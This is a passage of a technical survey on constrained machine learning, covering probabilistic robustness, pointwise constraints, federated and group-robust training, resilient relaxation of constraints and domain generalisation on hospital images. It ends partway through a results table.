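Robey and colleagues explain the high clean accuracy with a model in which images of two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The classifier is linear, and a perturbation may have a Euclidean length of up to $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation moves an image the full distance $\varepsilon$ towards the decision boundary. To withstand all but a fraction $\rho$ of random perturbations, the image only has to be about

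$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}$$

from the boundary, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With $\rho=0.01$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is $0.042\,\varepsilon$.

Let the two classes be equally common, with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of length 2 and $\varepsilon=1$. The best classifier misclassifies 2.3% of clean images. It fails on more than 1% of random perturbations for 2.5% of images, and under the worst perturbation for 15.9%. Robey and colleagues prove that the gap between the clean and random-perturbation failure rates shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, while the gap to the worst-case rate does not vanish.

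When the classes are equally common, the same classifier is optimal under all three measures. Probabilistic robustness barely reduces accuracy here because a random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions hardly moves the image towards the boundary. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method avoids the trade-off between accuracy and security.

### How many examples it takes

Robey and colleagues also argue that probabilistic robustness can be learned from as few examples as ordinary accuracy, even where worst-case robustness needs many more. Their proof uses a class of models constructed to have this property. For a tolerance of 1%, the VC dimension in their construction is 8 for the worst-case loss and 1 for the probabilistic loss.

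For some other classes, every proper learner fails, meaning every method that has to return a model from the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed this for worst-case robustness, using a class with a VC dimension of 1. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved the same for probabilistic robustness at every tolerance below 1. For any sample size, they construct a class in which some model has zero loss, but any proper learner has at least a 1-in-7 chance of returning a model with a loss above 1/8.

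In their construction, every model in the class already misclassifies exactly a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations around each of a set of points, which is the most the constraint allows. Any further error, however small its region, makes the point count as a failure, so the learner again has to detect tiny regions.

The sharp threshold causes this problem. Raman and colleagues show that ordinary training on a sample works for any class of finite VC dimension if the loss rises gradually with the share of misclassified perturbations. It also works if the learner only has to match the best model at a slightly stricter tolerance. The CVaR provides a gradual loss. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a 0-or-1 loss, the CVaR equals $\min(q/\rho,\,1)$, where $q$ is the share of perturbations the model misclassifies. Its slope is $1/\rho$, so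 the guarantee weakens as the tolerance $\rho$ shrinks.

### Misclassified images with zero loss

Bungert and colleagues found that the probabilistic loss is defective because it depends only on the perturbed copies of an image, not on the image itself. The loss is zero whenever a classifier labels at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of the perturbations correctly, even if it labels the original image wrongly. They illustrate this with a classifier for two data points in which a thin spike of the wrong class reaches one of the points. The spike's volume is below the tolerance $\rho$, so the classifier is optimal despite being wrong on half the data.

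The remedy counts an image as a failure if the classifier misclassifies the image itself or more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations. The corrected objective is the ordinary error rate plus a penalty on correctly classified points that lie too close to the decision boundary. Adversarial training has the same form with a larger penalty. For general losses, training minimises the larger of the clean loss and the CVaR.

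Bungert and colleagues study the CVaR version of probabilistic robustness. They prove that, under mild conditions and with an unrestricted choice of classifier, the lowest achievable loss converges to the worst-case optimum as the tolerance goes to zero. The classifiers themselves may not converge, however. In their counterexample, three points on a line carry 40%, 20% and 40% of the data, and the best worst-case loss is 20%. A classifier that mislabels the middle point also reaches 20% in the limit of zero tolerance, but an attacker can move the left point exactly onto the middle one, which raises the true worst-case loss to 60%. Uniformly drawn perturbations land exactly on the middle point with probability zero, so sampling them misses this attack. Drawing half of the perturbations from nearby real data instead restores convergence.

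### A limit on almost every input

Even with the corrected loss, the objective is still an average over images. Everywhere learning removes that average from the constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_1(f_\theta(x),y)\le c\ \ \text{for almost every }(x,y)\text{ in }D_1$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions only on a set of inputs with zero probability. Each input gets its own dual variable, so the Lagrangian contains the term $\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[\lambda(x,y)\,(\ell_1-c)]$. A training set of $N$ examples therefore has $N$ dual variables, and training gradually concentrates on the examples whose loss is hardest to bring under the limit.

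No finite sample can show that a constraint holds on almost every input. Boero and colleagues therefore adapt the PACC guarantee. Their version requires that, with high probability, the trained model violates the limit on at most a fraction $\gamma_0$ of inputs and has a nominal loss within $\gamma_0$ of the best feasible one.

For average constraints, such a guarantee nearly follows if sample averages are close to the expected losses for every model in the class at once. Boero and colleagues give a simple example where this is not enough. The model is a number $\theta$, the nominal loss is $(\theta-1)^2$, and the constraint requires $\theta\le x$ for almost every $x$ between 0 and 1. If $x$ can come arbitrarily close to zero, the only feasible values are $\theta\le0$, and the best nominal loss is 1.

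Training uses only $N$ draws of $x$ and sets $\theta$ to the smallest one. If $x$ is uniform, the smallest of 1,000 draws is about 0.001, and the nominal loss is about 0.002 too low. But if the probability of a draw below $x$ behaves like $e^{-1/x}$ near zero, the smallest of 1,000 draws is about 0.14, and the nominal loss is too low by 0.27. With a million draws, it is still too low by 0.14. Convergence is even slower for some other distributions.

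In both cases, the trained model violates the limit on only about one input in a thousand after 1,000 draws, so the constraint generalises well by this measure. However, training underestimates the nominal loss needed to satisfy the limit on every input, because a few inputs missing from the draws would force that loss up.

### Bounded dual variables and clipping

The optimal dual variables identify such inputs. Boero and colleagues show that $\lambda(x,y)$ measures the sensitivity of the optimum to the limit at an input, divided by the probability of drawing that input. If loosening the limit on a group of inputs lowers the nominal loss at a rate of 0.1, and the group makes up 1% of the data, the dual variable for that group is 10. If the group makes up 0.01%, it is 1,000. In the example with $\theta\le x$, all the weight falls on the single point $x=0$, which has zero probability, so the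 dual variable is infinite there.

If no optimal dual variable exceeds a bound $\gamma$, the error in the estimated dual value is at most

$$2\zeta_0+\gamma\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ bound the sampling errors of the nominal and constraint losses. A developer can enforce the bound by clipping, which means resetting any dual variable above $\gamma$ to $\gamma$ during training.

Clipping relaxes the problem by giving each input an allowance $u$, so that its loss may reach $c+u$, and adding $\gamma u$ to the objective. Since the smallest sufficient allowance is the excess loss, the relaxed problem adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ell_1-c)]$ to the nominal loss. This is a penalty method that ignores losses below $c$. The added term is also the second term of the CVaR formula with $\alpha$ fixed at $c$ and $\rho=1/\gamma$, but averaged over inputs instead of perturbations.

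The relaxation can be large. In the example with uniform $x$, the clipped solution is $\theta=2/(2+\gamma)$. With $\gamma=5$, the model exceeds the limit on 29% of inputs. Reducing this share to 2% requires $\gamma=98$, and the error bound grows with $\gamma$.

Boero and colleagues also show a case where clipping helps. They fitted polynomials to a noisy sine curve, requiring the fit to pass within a set distance of every training point. The strict fit bent to reach a few hard-to-fit points. The clipped fit missed some training points, but it was smoother and violated the distance limit less often on new data.

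For neural networks, the guarantees include an approximation error, as they do for average constraints. But for pointwise constraints, the approximation must be close at almost every input, which is harder than being close on average. Boero and colleagues also state that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian satisfies every constraint on the training sample, but their proof wrongly assumes that if the excesses of several models average to zero on every example, at least one of the models must satisfy all the constraints. If two models have excesses of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ on two examples, the excesses average to zero on both examples, yet each model violates one constraint, and this can easily happen when there are thousands of constraints.

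### Predicting whether language-model agents will succeed

Boero and colleagues tested everywhere learning on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark about teams of language-model agents. Each example pairs a programming problem with a workflow, a graph showing which agents pass their output to which others. The classifier predicts whether the workflow will solve the problem. It uses a pretrained language model to turn the agents' prompts and the problem into vectors, then combines them with a graph neural network. The data contain 7,362 examples built from 38 workflows and 233 problems, and 80% of the examples are for training.

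They first trained the classifier in the ordinary way and set $c$ to the 75th percentile of its cross-entropy losses, so its loss exceeded the limit on a quarter of the training examples. They then trained with one dual variable per example, with and without clipping at 5, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

The constrained classifier had fewer examples with very high losses than the ordinary one, but also fewer with very low losses. It helped mainly on problems from HumanEval, which are rarer in the data and harder to predict than those from the other source, MBPP. The HumanEval problems ended up with larger dual variables, although the training algorithm had no information about each problem's source. Constrained training lowered their test loss by 8% and raised their accuracy by 7.5%, both in relative terms, compared with ordinary training. Clipping made the results vary less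 between seeds.

This supports the claim that pointwise constraints can find and help a neglected group. But the test set has only about 740 examples, fewer than half of them from HumanEval, and the only comparison is with ordinary training. A developer who knew that the group existed might have done as well by giving HumanEval examples a larger fixed weight. The limit also reduced the number of high losses without eliminating them, so the classifier did not meet its constraint everywhere.

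### When each kind of limit makes sense

A limit on average loss is easier to satisfy than a pointwise limit, and easier to check, because a test sample estimates the average directly. If a model meets a pointwise limit on all of 10,000 test inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it violates the limit on at most 0.03% of inputs, but we don't learn how large those violations are.

Pointwise limits are also sensitive to bad data. Suppose two identical images have different labels. No model can give both labels a probability above one half, so no network, however large, can meet a cross-entropy limit below 0.69 on both. Two such images among 50,000 would hardly change the average loss. If the mislabelled image has no duplicate, a large network can satisfy the limit by memorising the wrong label.

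The objection that averages hide failures is therefore strongest when individual failures are serious and the labels are reliable, as with a dosing system that must keep every recommendation within a safe range. When labels are noisy, a limit on the CVaR over inputs is a reasonable compromise. It caps the average loss on, say, the worst 5% of inputs, whichever those are, and no single example in a large dataset can make it infeasible. A developer who already knows which groups are at risk can limit the average loss for each group, which needs far fewer dual variables than a limit for each input.

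## Shift across known groups and clients: choosing constraint levels that can be met

When a developer knows the groups in advance, they have data from every constraint distribution. A hospital network can average the loss over each hospital's patients without attacking the model or simulating a shift. The hard part is choosing constraint levels that a single model can meet for every group without doing badly on most of them.

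### Clients with their own data

Federated learning trains one model on the data of many clients, such as phones or hospitals, without collecting the raw data in one place. In the usual algorithm, federated averaging, a central server sends the current weights to the clients. Each client trains on its own data for a few steps and returns its weights, which the server averages. Clients drop in and out of training. *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025) attributes this to battery level, device use and network service, and notes that the server often doesn't know the pattern of participation.

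A model with a low average loss can still do badly on clients with unusual data. Shen, Cervino and colleagues (2022), in *An Agnostic Approach to Federated Learning with Class Imbalance*, therefore limited how far any client's loss may exceed the average:

$$\min_\theta\ R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_c(\theta)-R(\theta)\le\varepsilon,\quad c=1,\dots,C$$

Here $R_c$ is the expected loss on client $c$'s data, $R$ is the average of these losses over all $C$ clients, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The method is for data in which some classes are rare. As *An Agnostic Approach to Federated Learning with Class Imbalance* explains, a class that dominates one client's data can be rare in the whole population, and because of the privacy requirement, training has to correct the imbalance without identifying the rare class. Shen and colleagues saw the largest improvement when each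 client held data from only one class.

Writing $\Lambda$ for the sum of the dual variables, the Lagrangian gives client $c$'s loss a weight of

$$\frac{1-\Lambda}{C}+\lambda_c$$

Each client can update its $\lambda_c$ from its own loss and the average loss. The server needs only averages, and Hounie and colleagues point out that encryption lets it compute them without access to any single client's values.

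If $\Lambda$ exceeds 1, clients with a dual variable of zero get a negative weight, so training raises their loss. This can happen because the constraint limits a difference, which shrinks when the loss of the well-served clients rises. In the extreme case, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of 2.3 on every client, so it meets the constraint for any $\varepsilon$ even though its predictions are useless.

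### Minimising the worst group's loss

A developer can avoid choosing a level by minimising the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta)$$

This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Every model has a worst group, so the problem is always feasible. The solution also limits the loss when the proportions of the groups change, because the loss on any mixture of groups is at most the loss on the worst one. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) proposed this objective for clients.

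Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied group DRO to large networks. Their algorithm keeps one weight per group, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. They built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can classify most images correctly by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

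| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty and size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

In the first two rows, both networks classified every training image correctly. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, changing the group weights has almost no effect, and any remaining failure comes from poor generalisation. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ordinary training here. Their results on the other two datasets fit that conclusion, but on Waterbirds group DRO still gained 17 points.

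Their remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual. The network then had to make some training errors, which fell on the rare groups under ordinary training but were spread more evenly under group DRO. The constraint on clients has the same weakness. If a large network brings every client's training loss close to zero, all the losses are within $\varepsilon$ of the average and the dual variables fall to zero, even if the network does badly on new data from some clients.

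The size adjustment in the last row adds a constant divided by $\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. The constant that did best in validation was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In a constrained problem, a developer could do the same by setting stricter levels for smaller groups.

Much of the improvement did not require group DRO. In a comparison with more tuning, ordinary training reached 63.7% accuracy on the worst group, sampling all groups equally often reached 88.0%, and group DRO reached 91.4%. But on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, against 77.7% for group DRO. In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that balancing the groups in the training data was competitive with group DRO on several of these benchmarks. The same year,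 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues got similarly good results by taking ordinarily trained networks and retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set. This suggests that the networks had already learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

### One unusual client

A small example shows how much one client can raise the others' losses. Suppose ten clients share a model with a single parameter $\theta$. Nine have loss $\theta^2$, and the tenth has loss $(\theta-1)^2$.

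| Requirement | $\theta$ | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| At most 0.1 above average | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.309 | 0.209 |
| Lowest worst-client loss | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The constraint lowers the tenth client's loss by 0.50 and raises each of the others by 0.19. Whether this is a fair exchange can't be determined mathematically, because it depends on what the losses mean.

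The exchange is clearly bad if the tenth client has faulty labels. Suppose these add 1.5 to its loss whatever the model does. To keep that loss within 0.1 of the average, $\theta$ now has to rise to 1.194, past the tenth client's own optimum of 1. The tenth client's loss is then 1.54 and that of the others 1.43, compared with 1.5 and 1 at $\theta=1$, so the constraint has made all ten clients worse off. The dual variable is 1.22, which gives the other nine clients negative weights.

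Capping each client's loss, rather than its distance from the average, prevents this levelling down. But a cap can be infeasible. Even with clean labels, no $\theta$ gives all ten clients a loss of at most 0.16, because nine of them meet that cap only when $\theta\le0.4$ and the tenth only when $\theta\ge0.6$.

Shen and colleagues limited the influence of such clients by clipping the dual variables at a fixed value. As with pointwise constraints, this loosens the requirement for the clients that are hardest to satisfy, but the developer chooses a maximum weight and learns only afterwards how much each requirement was loosened.

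### Letting training relax the levels

Hounie and colleagues make the loosening part of the problem. In resilient constrained learning, each constraint gets a relaxation $u_i\ge0$, and the developer chooses a function $h(u)$ that puts a cost on relaxing:

$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\ell_0]+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D_i}[\ell_i]\le c_i+u_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The penalty $h(u)$ for relaxing the constraints by $u$ is zero when $u=0$ and grows at least linearly. A common choice is $h(u)=\alpha\sum_i u_i^2$, where a larger $\alpha$ penalizes relaxation more heavily.

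Relaxing a constraint a little further lowers the best nominal loss at a rate equal to the dual variable, and raises the cost at a rate equal to the slope of $h$. Training should therefore keep relaxing while the dual variable is larger than the slope, and stop at the resilient equilibrium, where

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_i}(u^\star)=\lambda_i^\star(u^\star)$$

Such an equilibrium exists if the best nominal loss is a convex function of the relaxations. This convexity holds for rich classes of models, even when the losses are non-convex. The equilibrium is unique if $h$ is strictly convex.

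The example with ten clients is simple enough to solve by hand. If the tenth client's loss may exceed the average by $0.1+u$, its dual variable is

$$\lambda(u)=0.383-0.617\,u$$

for relaxations up to 0.62, where the constraint stops mattering. With $h(u)=\alpha u^2$, the slope of the cost is $2\alpha u$. Setting the two equal gives $u^\star=0.383/(2\alpha+0.617)$.

| $\alpha$ | Relaxation $u^\star$ | Dual variable | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth | Average |
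|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 0.034 | 0.665 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.132 | 0.406 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.371 | 0.188 | 0.320 | 0.202 |
| No relaxation | 0 | 0.383 | 0.198 | 0.309 | 0.209 |

At $\alpha=1$, relaxing the constraint by a further 0.01 would lower the average loss by about 0.003 and raise the penalty for relaxation by the same amount. The developer still has to choose $\alpha$, but no longer has to choose a separate constraint level for every client.

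The training loop needs one more line. After updating the model, it adjusts each relaxation:

$$u_i\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ u_i-\eta_u\Big[\frac{\partial h}{\partial u_i}(u)-\lambda_i\Big]\Big)$$

The dual update then compares the loss with $c_i+u_i$ instead of $c_i$. A constraint that stays violated builds up a large dual variable, which pushes up its relaxation, which in turn slows the growth of the dual variable. In the federated version, each client can do this locally, so the server learns nothing new. (The published pseudocode for that version leaves the average loss and $\varepsilon$ out of the dual update. Anyone reproducing it should put them back.)

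Hounie and colleagues distinguish their method from adding penalties to the objective. The distinction is narrower than it sounds. As with clipping, the cheapest relaxation equals the violation itself, so with a quadratic cost the resilient problem amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\ell_0]+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_i}[\ell_i]-c_i\big)^2$$

This is a penalty on squared violations, so the effective weight on each constraint grows with its violation instead of staying fixed. Dual variables are still convenient for solving it, because squaring a noisy average from a small batch overestimates the true square in expectation.

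A quadratic cost also has zero slope at zero, so a very small relaxation adds almost nothing to the objective. Every constraint with a positive dual variable therefore ends up somewhat relaxed, including those the model could have met with only a modest increase in its loss. A developer can avoid this by using $h(u)=\beta u+\alpha u^2$, which relaxes a constraint only if its dual variable would otherwise exceed $\beta$. In the example, any $\beta$ above 0.383 keeps the original limit.

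### How relaxing helps with sampling error

Large dual variables amplify sampling error. Relaxing the hardest constraints makes those variables smaller, so a relaxed problem is easier to estimate from the same data.

Hounie and colleagues demonstrate this on the case from Chamon and colleagues in which sampling error always excludes the best model. Of the four candidates, the best feasible one has a nominal loss of 1/16, and another has a loss of 1/32 but violates a constraint by 1/2. A fixed relaxation has to be large enough to absorb the sampling error but small enough to exclude the infeasible candidate. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2$ on the relaxation $u$, admitting the infeasible candidate adds a penalty of about 1/8, far more than the 1/32 reduction in loss, while admitting the best feasible one adds almost none. The probability of choosing the best feasible candidate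 then approaches 1 as the sample grows.

### Results with 100 simulated clients

Hounie and colleagues tested the method by dividing CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST unevenly among 100 simulated clients. They made three of the ten classes rare by keeping only 10% or 20% of their training images. The tolerance was $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the cost was $\lVert u\rVert^2$. All clients took part in all 500 communication rounds, so the experiments do not test the effect of clients dropping out.

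They ranked the clients by test accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank.

| Dataset, share of rare-class images kept | Ranks that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 77% | 1.5 points | 10.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 79% | 2.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92% | 4.8 points | 23.3 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 94% | 2.6 points | 19.4 points |

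Most ranks gained a little and a few lost a lot. Comparing ranks can hide changes to individual clients. If one client fell from 90% to 60% and another rose from 60% to 90%, the table would show no change. But the comparison can't overstate the largest loss, so if both methods ran on the same clients, at least one client on Fashion-MNIST lost 23.3 points or more.

The gain in average accuracy was small, and the gap between the best and worst clients widened in every setting:

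| Dataset, share of rare-class images kept | Mean accuracy, constrained | Mean accuracy, resilient | Best minus worst client, constrained | Best minus worst client, resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 35.8 points | 46.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 32.0 points | 41.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 28.6 points | 50.6 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 28.6 points | 45.8 points |

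On CIFAR-10, the worst-served clients lost around ten points of accuracy, while the average rose by at most 0.2. Hounie and colleagues report that the resilient method left fewer clients in violation of their constraints and produced smaller violations on test data. They don't specify whether they measured violations against the original constraint level or the relaxed one. The wider spread in accuracy suggests the relaxed one, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well the method protects clients.

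The choice of cost matters most for those clients. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% of the rare images, Hounie and colleagues replaced the quadratic cost with one that depends only on the largest relaxation. The gap between the best and worst clients fell from 50.6 to 28.1 points, about the same as without relaxation, and mean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.7%.

### When the requirement itself is wrong

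A second set of experiments suits the method better. Hounie and colleagues made several versions of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits by randomly rotating, shifting or rescaling the images. They trained on each version with three constraints, which required a loss of at most 0.1 under each of rotation, translation and scaling. Here the developer has to generate the transformed images, but the question of how to choose the constraint levels is the same. Some of the constraints are misguided, because turning a digit in an upright dataset can change its meaning, as when a 6 becomes a 9.

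| Training on MNIST | Rotated, full | Rotated, partial | Translated | Scaled | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augerino | 97.78% | 96.38% | 94.65% | 97.53% | 98.44% |
| Unconstrained | 94.49% | 96.25% | 94.64% | 97.47% | 98.45% |
| Constrained | 94.55% | 96.90% | 93.74% | 97.92% | 98.74% |
| Resilient | 95.38% | 97.19% | 95.21% | 98.20% | 98.86% |

Resilient training beat both constrained and unconstrained training on all five versions. Its largest gain over constrained training was 1.5 points, on translated digits, where the fixed constraints had performed worse than no constraints. Augerino, a method designed to learn which transformations leave the label unchanged, beat resilient training by 2.4 points on fully rotated digits but did worse on the other four versions. The relaxations stayed small for the transformation built into the dataset and grew for the others, so their sizes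 indicated which requirements fitted the data.

On Fashion-MNIST the ranking was similar, with resilient training 0.5 to 1.5 points ahead of constrained training. But a linear cost beat the quadratic one by 0.1 to 0.7 points over three runs, and in theory a linear cost is equivalent to a fixed penalty whenever the constraints are violated or just met. As with DALE, the experiments are stronger evidence that adapting the trade-off automatically works than that a well-chosen fixed penalty would do worse.

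### Whether the hardest requirement should give way

Relaxing the hardest constraint makes sense for the digits, where the difficulty shows that the requirement was mistaken. With clients, a constraint can also be hard to meet because the group it covers is small. Hounie and colleagues found that the clients with the highest share of rare-class images received the largest relaxations. Minimizing the average loss already gives little weight to these clients.

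In medicine, the clients with the highest loss may be the people the model is meant to help. *Cross-device Federated Learning for Mobile Health Diagnostics* (2023) considers phones that screen their owners for COVID-19. Most owners are healthy, so the model tends to have a higher loss on those who are ill. The paper's method, FedLoss, gives clients with a higher loss more weight when the server averages their models. Resilient learning also raises the weight of these clients at first, but then loosens the requirement on their loss. A screening tool that loosened this requirement mainly for sick people would be of little use for detecting illness, even though its average accuracy would be good.

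The best argument for relaxation is that a developer whose requirements can't all be met has to give something up. If training never converges, or a dual variable is clipped, requirements can go unmet without anyone having decided to relax them. Resilient training at least reports how much each client's requirement was relaxed, $u_c$, so the developer can check labels or collect more data where $u_c$ is large. Relaxing a requirement is also right when a client's labels are faulty, as in the example where the constraint hurt everyone.

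However, faulty labels and a neglected minority can't be distinguished during training, because both produce a large dual variable. Someone who knows why the constraint is hard to meet therefore has to decide whether to relax it, and they can implement that decision through the cost function. They can fix $u_c=0$ for a protected group, assign a higher cost to relaxing its constraint, or apply the cost to the largest relaxation. The Fashion-MNIST result suggests that this kind of protection can work with little loss of accuracy, since it lowered mean accuracy by 0.7 points and returned the gap between clients to its former size.

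The case for refusing to relax a constraint is stronger when the constraint is a safety limit. The equilibrium allows a higher loss on the constraint in exchange for a lower nominal loss. For a limit on dangerous dosing errors, that exchange may be unacceptable at any rate the developer could set through $h$. If no model meets the limit, a relaxed model may help diagnose the problem, but the sensible conclusion is that the system isn't ready to deploy.

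### Requiring equality

Some requirements on groups set an exact target instead of a maximum. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, by Barthakur and Chamon, extends the theory of constrained learning to such requirements.

The algorithm needs only a small change. The update no longer resets negative values of the dual variable to zero, because the dual variable of an equality constraint may be negative. The variable rises while a group's rate is above the target and falls while the rate is below it. Training pushes the rate down when the variable is positive and up when it is negative.

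The guarantees need stronger assumptions for equality constraints than for inequalities. For inequalities, the theory requires one model that meets every limit with some room to spare, but no model can meet an equality with room to spare. Barthakur and Chamon instead assume that, after any small change to the targets, some model meets the new targets. The obvious way to write demographic parity, which sets each group's rate equal to the overall rate, breaks this assumption if the groups don't overlap and together make up the whole population. The differences between the group rates and the overall rate, weighted by group size, then always sum to zero, so no model can make them all positive. A developer can fix this by leaving out one group's constraint, which the others already imply.

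Two inequalities that keep the difference between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ can also approximate an equality. Barthakur and Chamon compared the approaches on the COMPAS dataset on reoffending. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the gap between groups was about as small as with the equality, and the dual variables were indistinguishable from those for the equality. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, both differed noticeably. Developers who use equality constraints don't have to choose a tolerance, but a tight tolerance gave nearly the same classifier.

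In another experiment, they required the training loss to be zero in every class of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while keeping the weights small. The constraints did not improve accuracy, which stayed at 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 76.1% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100. But the dual variables on CIFAR-100 had a correlation of 0.89 with the test error rates of the classes. They therefore indicated which classes were weak, which the training losses could not do because a network that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error in every class.

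## Shifts that must be simulated: learned and sampled transformations

A hospital can't average a model's loss over images from a scanner it hasn't bought. To prepare the model for that scanner, its developers have to simulate the images. They can list likely changes by hand, such as darkening or slight rotation, or train a second network to imitate the differences between the scanners they already have. In both cases the constraint limits the loss on simulated images, so its usefulness depends on how closely these resemble the real ones.

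### One transformation for every unseen domain

Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on data from a few sources, called domains, so that it also works on domains it has never seen. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, state the goal as a worst case over the set $E$ of all possible domains:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in E}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\big]$$

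Here $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are an input and its label in domain $e$. The developer has data from only a few members of $E$. The task is impossible without further assumptions, because an unseen hospital could swap the meanings of the labels.

Robey and colleagues assume that a single function $G$ produces every domain from the same underlying data, so that $X^e=G(X,e)$. For microscope images, $X$ is the tissue, $e$ describes a hospital's stain and scanner, and $G(X,e)$ is the resulting image. They also assume that the domain affects the image but not the label, so a different stain does not change whether the tissue is labelled as a tumour.

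With these assumptions, the loss in every domain becomes an average over the same underlying pairs $(X,Y)$. If the classifier also gives the same prediction for $x$ and for every $G(x,e)$, its loss is identical in all domains and the maximum drops out:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,e))\ \text{ for almost every }x\text{ and every }e\in E$$

The infinite family of unknown distributions has become one distribution with an invariance constraint.

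Exact invariance can restrict a classifier more than the developer intends. Suppose the underlying data contain handwritten sixes at every angle, and the domains differ by rotations of up to 30 degrees. The classifier must then treat an upright 6 like a 6 rotated by 30 degrees, and a 6 rotated by 30 degrees like one rotated by 60. After six steps the digit is upside down, so the classifier can't tell a 6 from a 9.

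The version that Robey and colleagues train on is looser. It requires the average difference between the two predictions, measured by the KL divergence, to be at most a margin $\gamma$ in each domain:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(G(X,e))\big)\big]\le\gamma$$

This is an ordinary limit on an expected loss, so primal-dual training applies.

### Learning the transformation from the training domains

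Nobody can write a formula for the difference between two hospitals' stains, so Robey and colleagues learn an approximation of $G$ with MUNIT, a network that Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2018 for translating images from one style to another. One part of MUNIT splits an image into its content and a short code for its style, and the other combines content and code into an image. Changing the code while keeping the content gives the same cells in different colours.

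They train MUNIT on images from the training domains first, then train the classifier as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images from all the training domains.
2. Split each image into content and style, discard the style code, draw a new one from a normal distribution, and generate a new image.
3. Average the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions on the original and generated images.
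4. Take a gradient step on the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this average.
5. Update the dual variable $\lambda$ as before, with $\gamma$ as the constraint level.

The generator stays fixed while the classifier trains, so the generated images are a distribution shift rather than an adversarial perturbation. Sampling an image from the constraint distribution takes one run of the generator and no search.

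The algorithm also uses a single dual variable for all domains, which turns a limit for each domain into a limit on the average over random style codes. Suppose 95% of the codes produce a divergence of 0.01 and the other 5% produce 0.3. The average, 0.0245, satisfies the margin of 0.025 that Robey and colleagues used in one experiment, even though the classifier's predictions change a lot for 5% of the codes.

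Their theory bounds the gap between the optimum over all domains and the value that training computes from the training domains. The bound adds a margin term to the earlier bound on the duality gap, but has no term for how well the training domains represent the unseen ones. If every training hospital uses the same stain, two classifiers can have the same training loss and both meet the constraint, even though one fails when the stain changes.

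### Results on hospital images

Camelyon17-WILDS contains about 400,000 small microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour cells. Developers train on images from three hospitals, choose settings on a fourth and test on the fifth. FMoW-WILDS has about 500,000 aerial images labelled by land use, and its domains are years and regions.

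| Training | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
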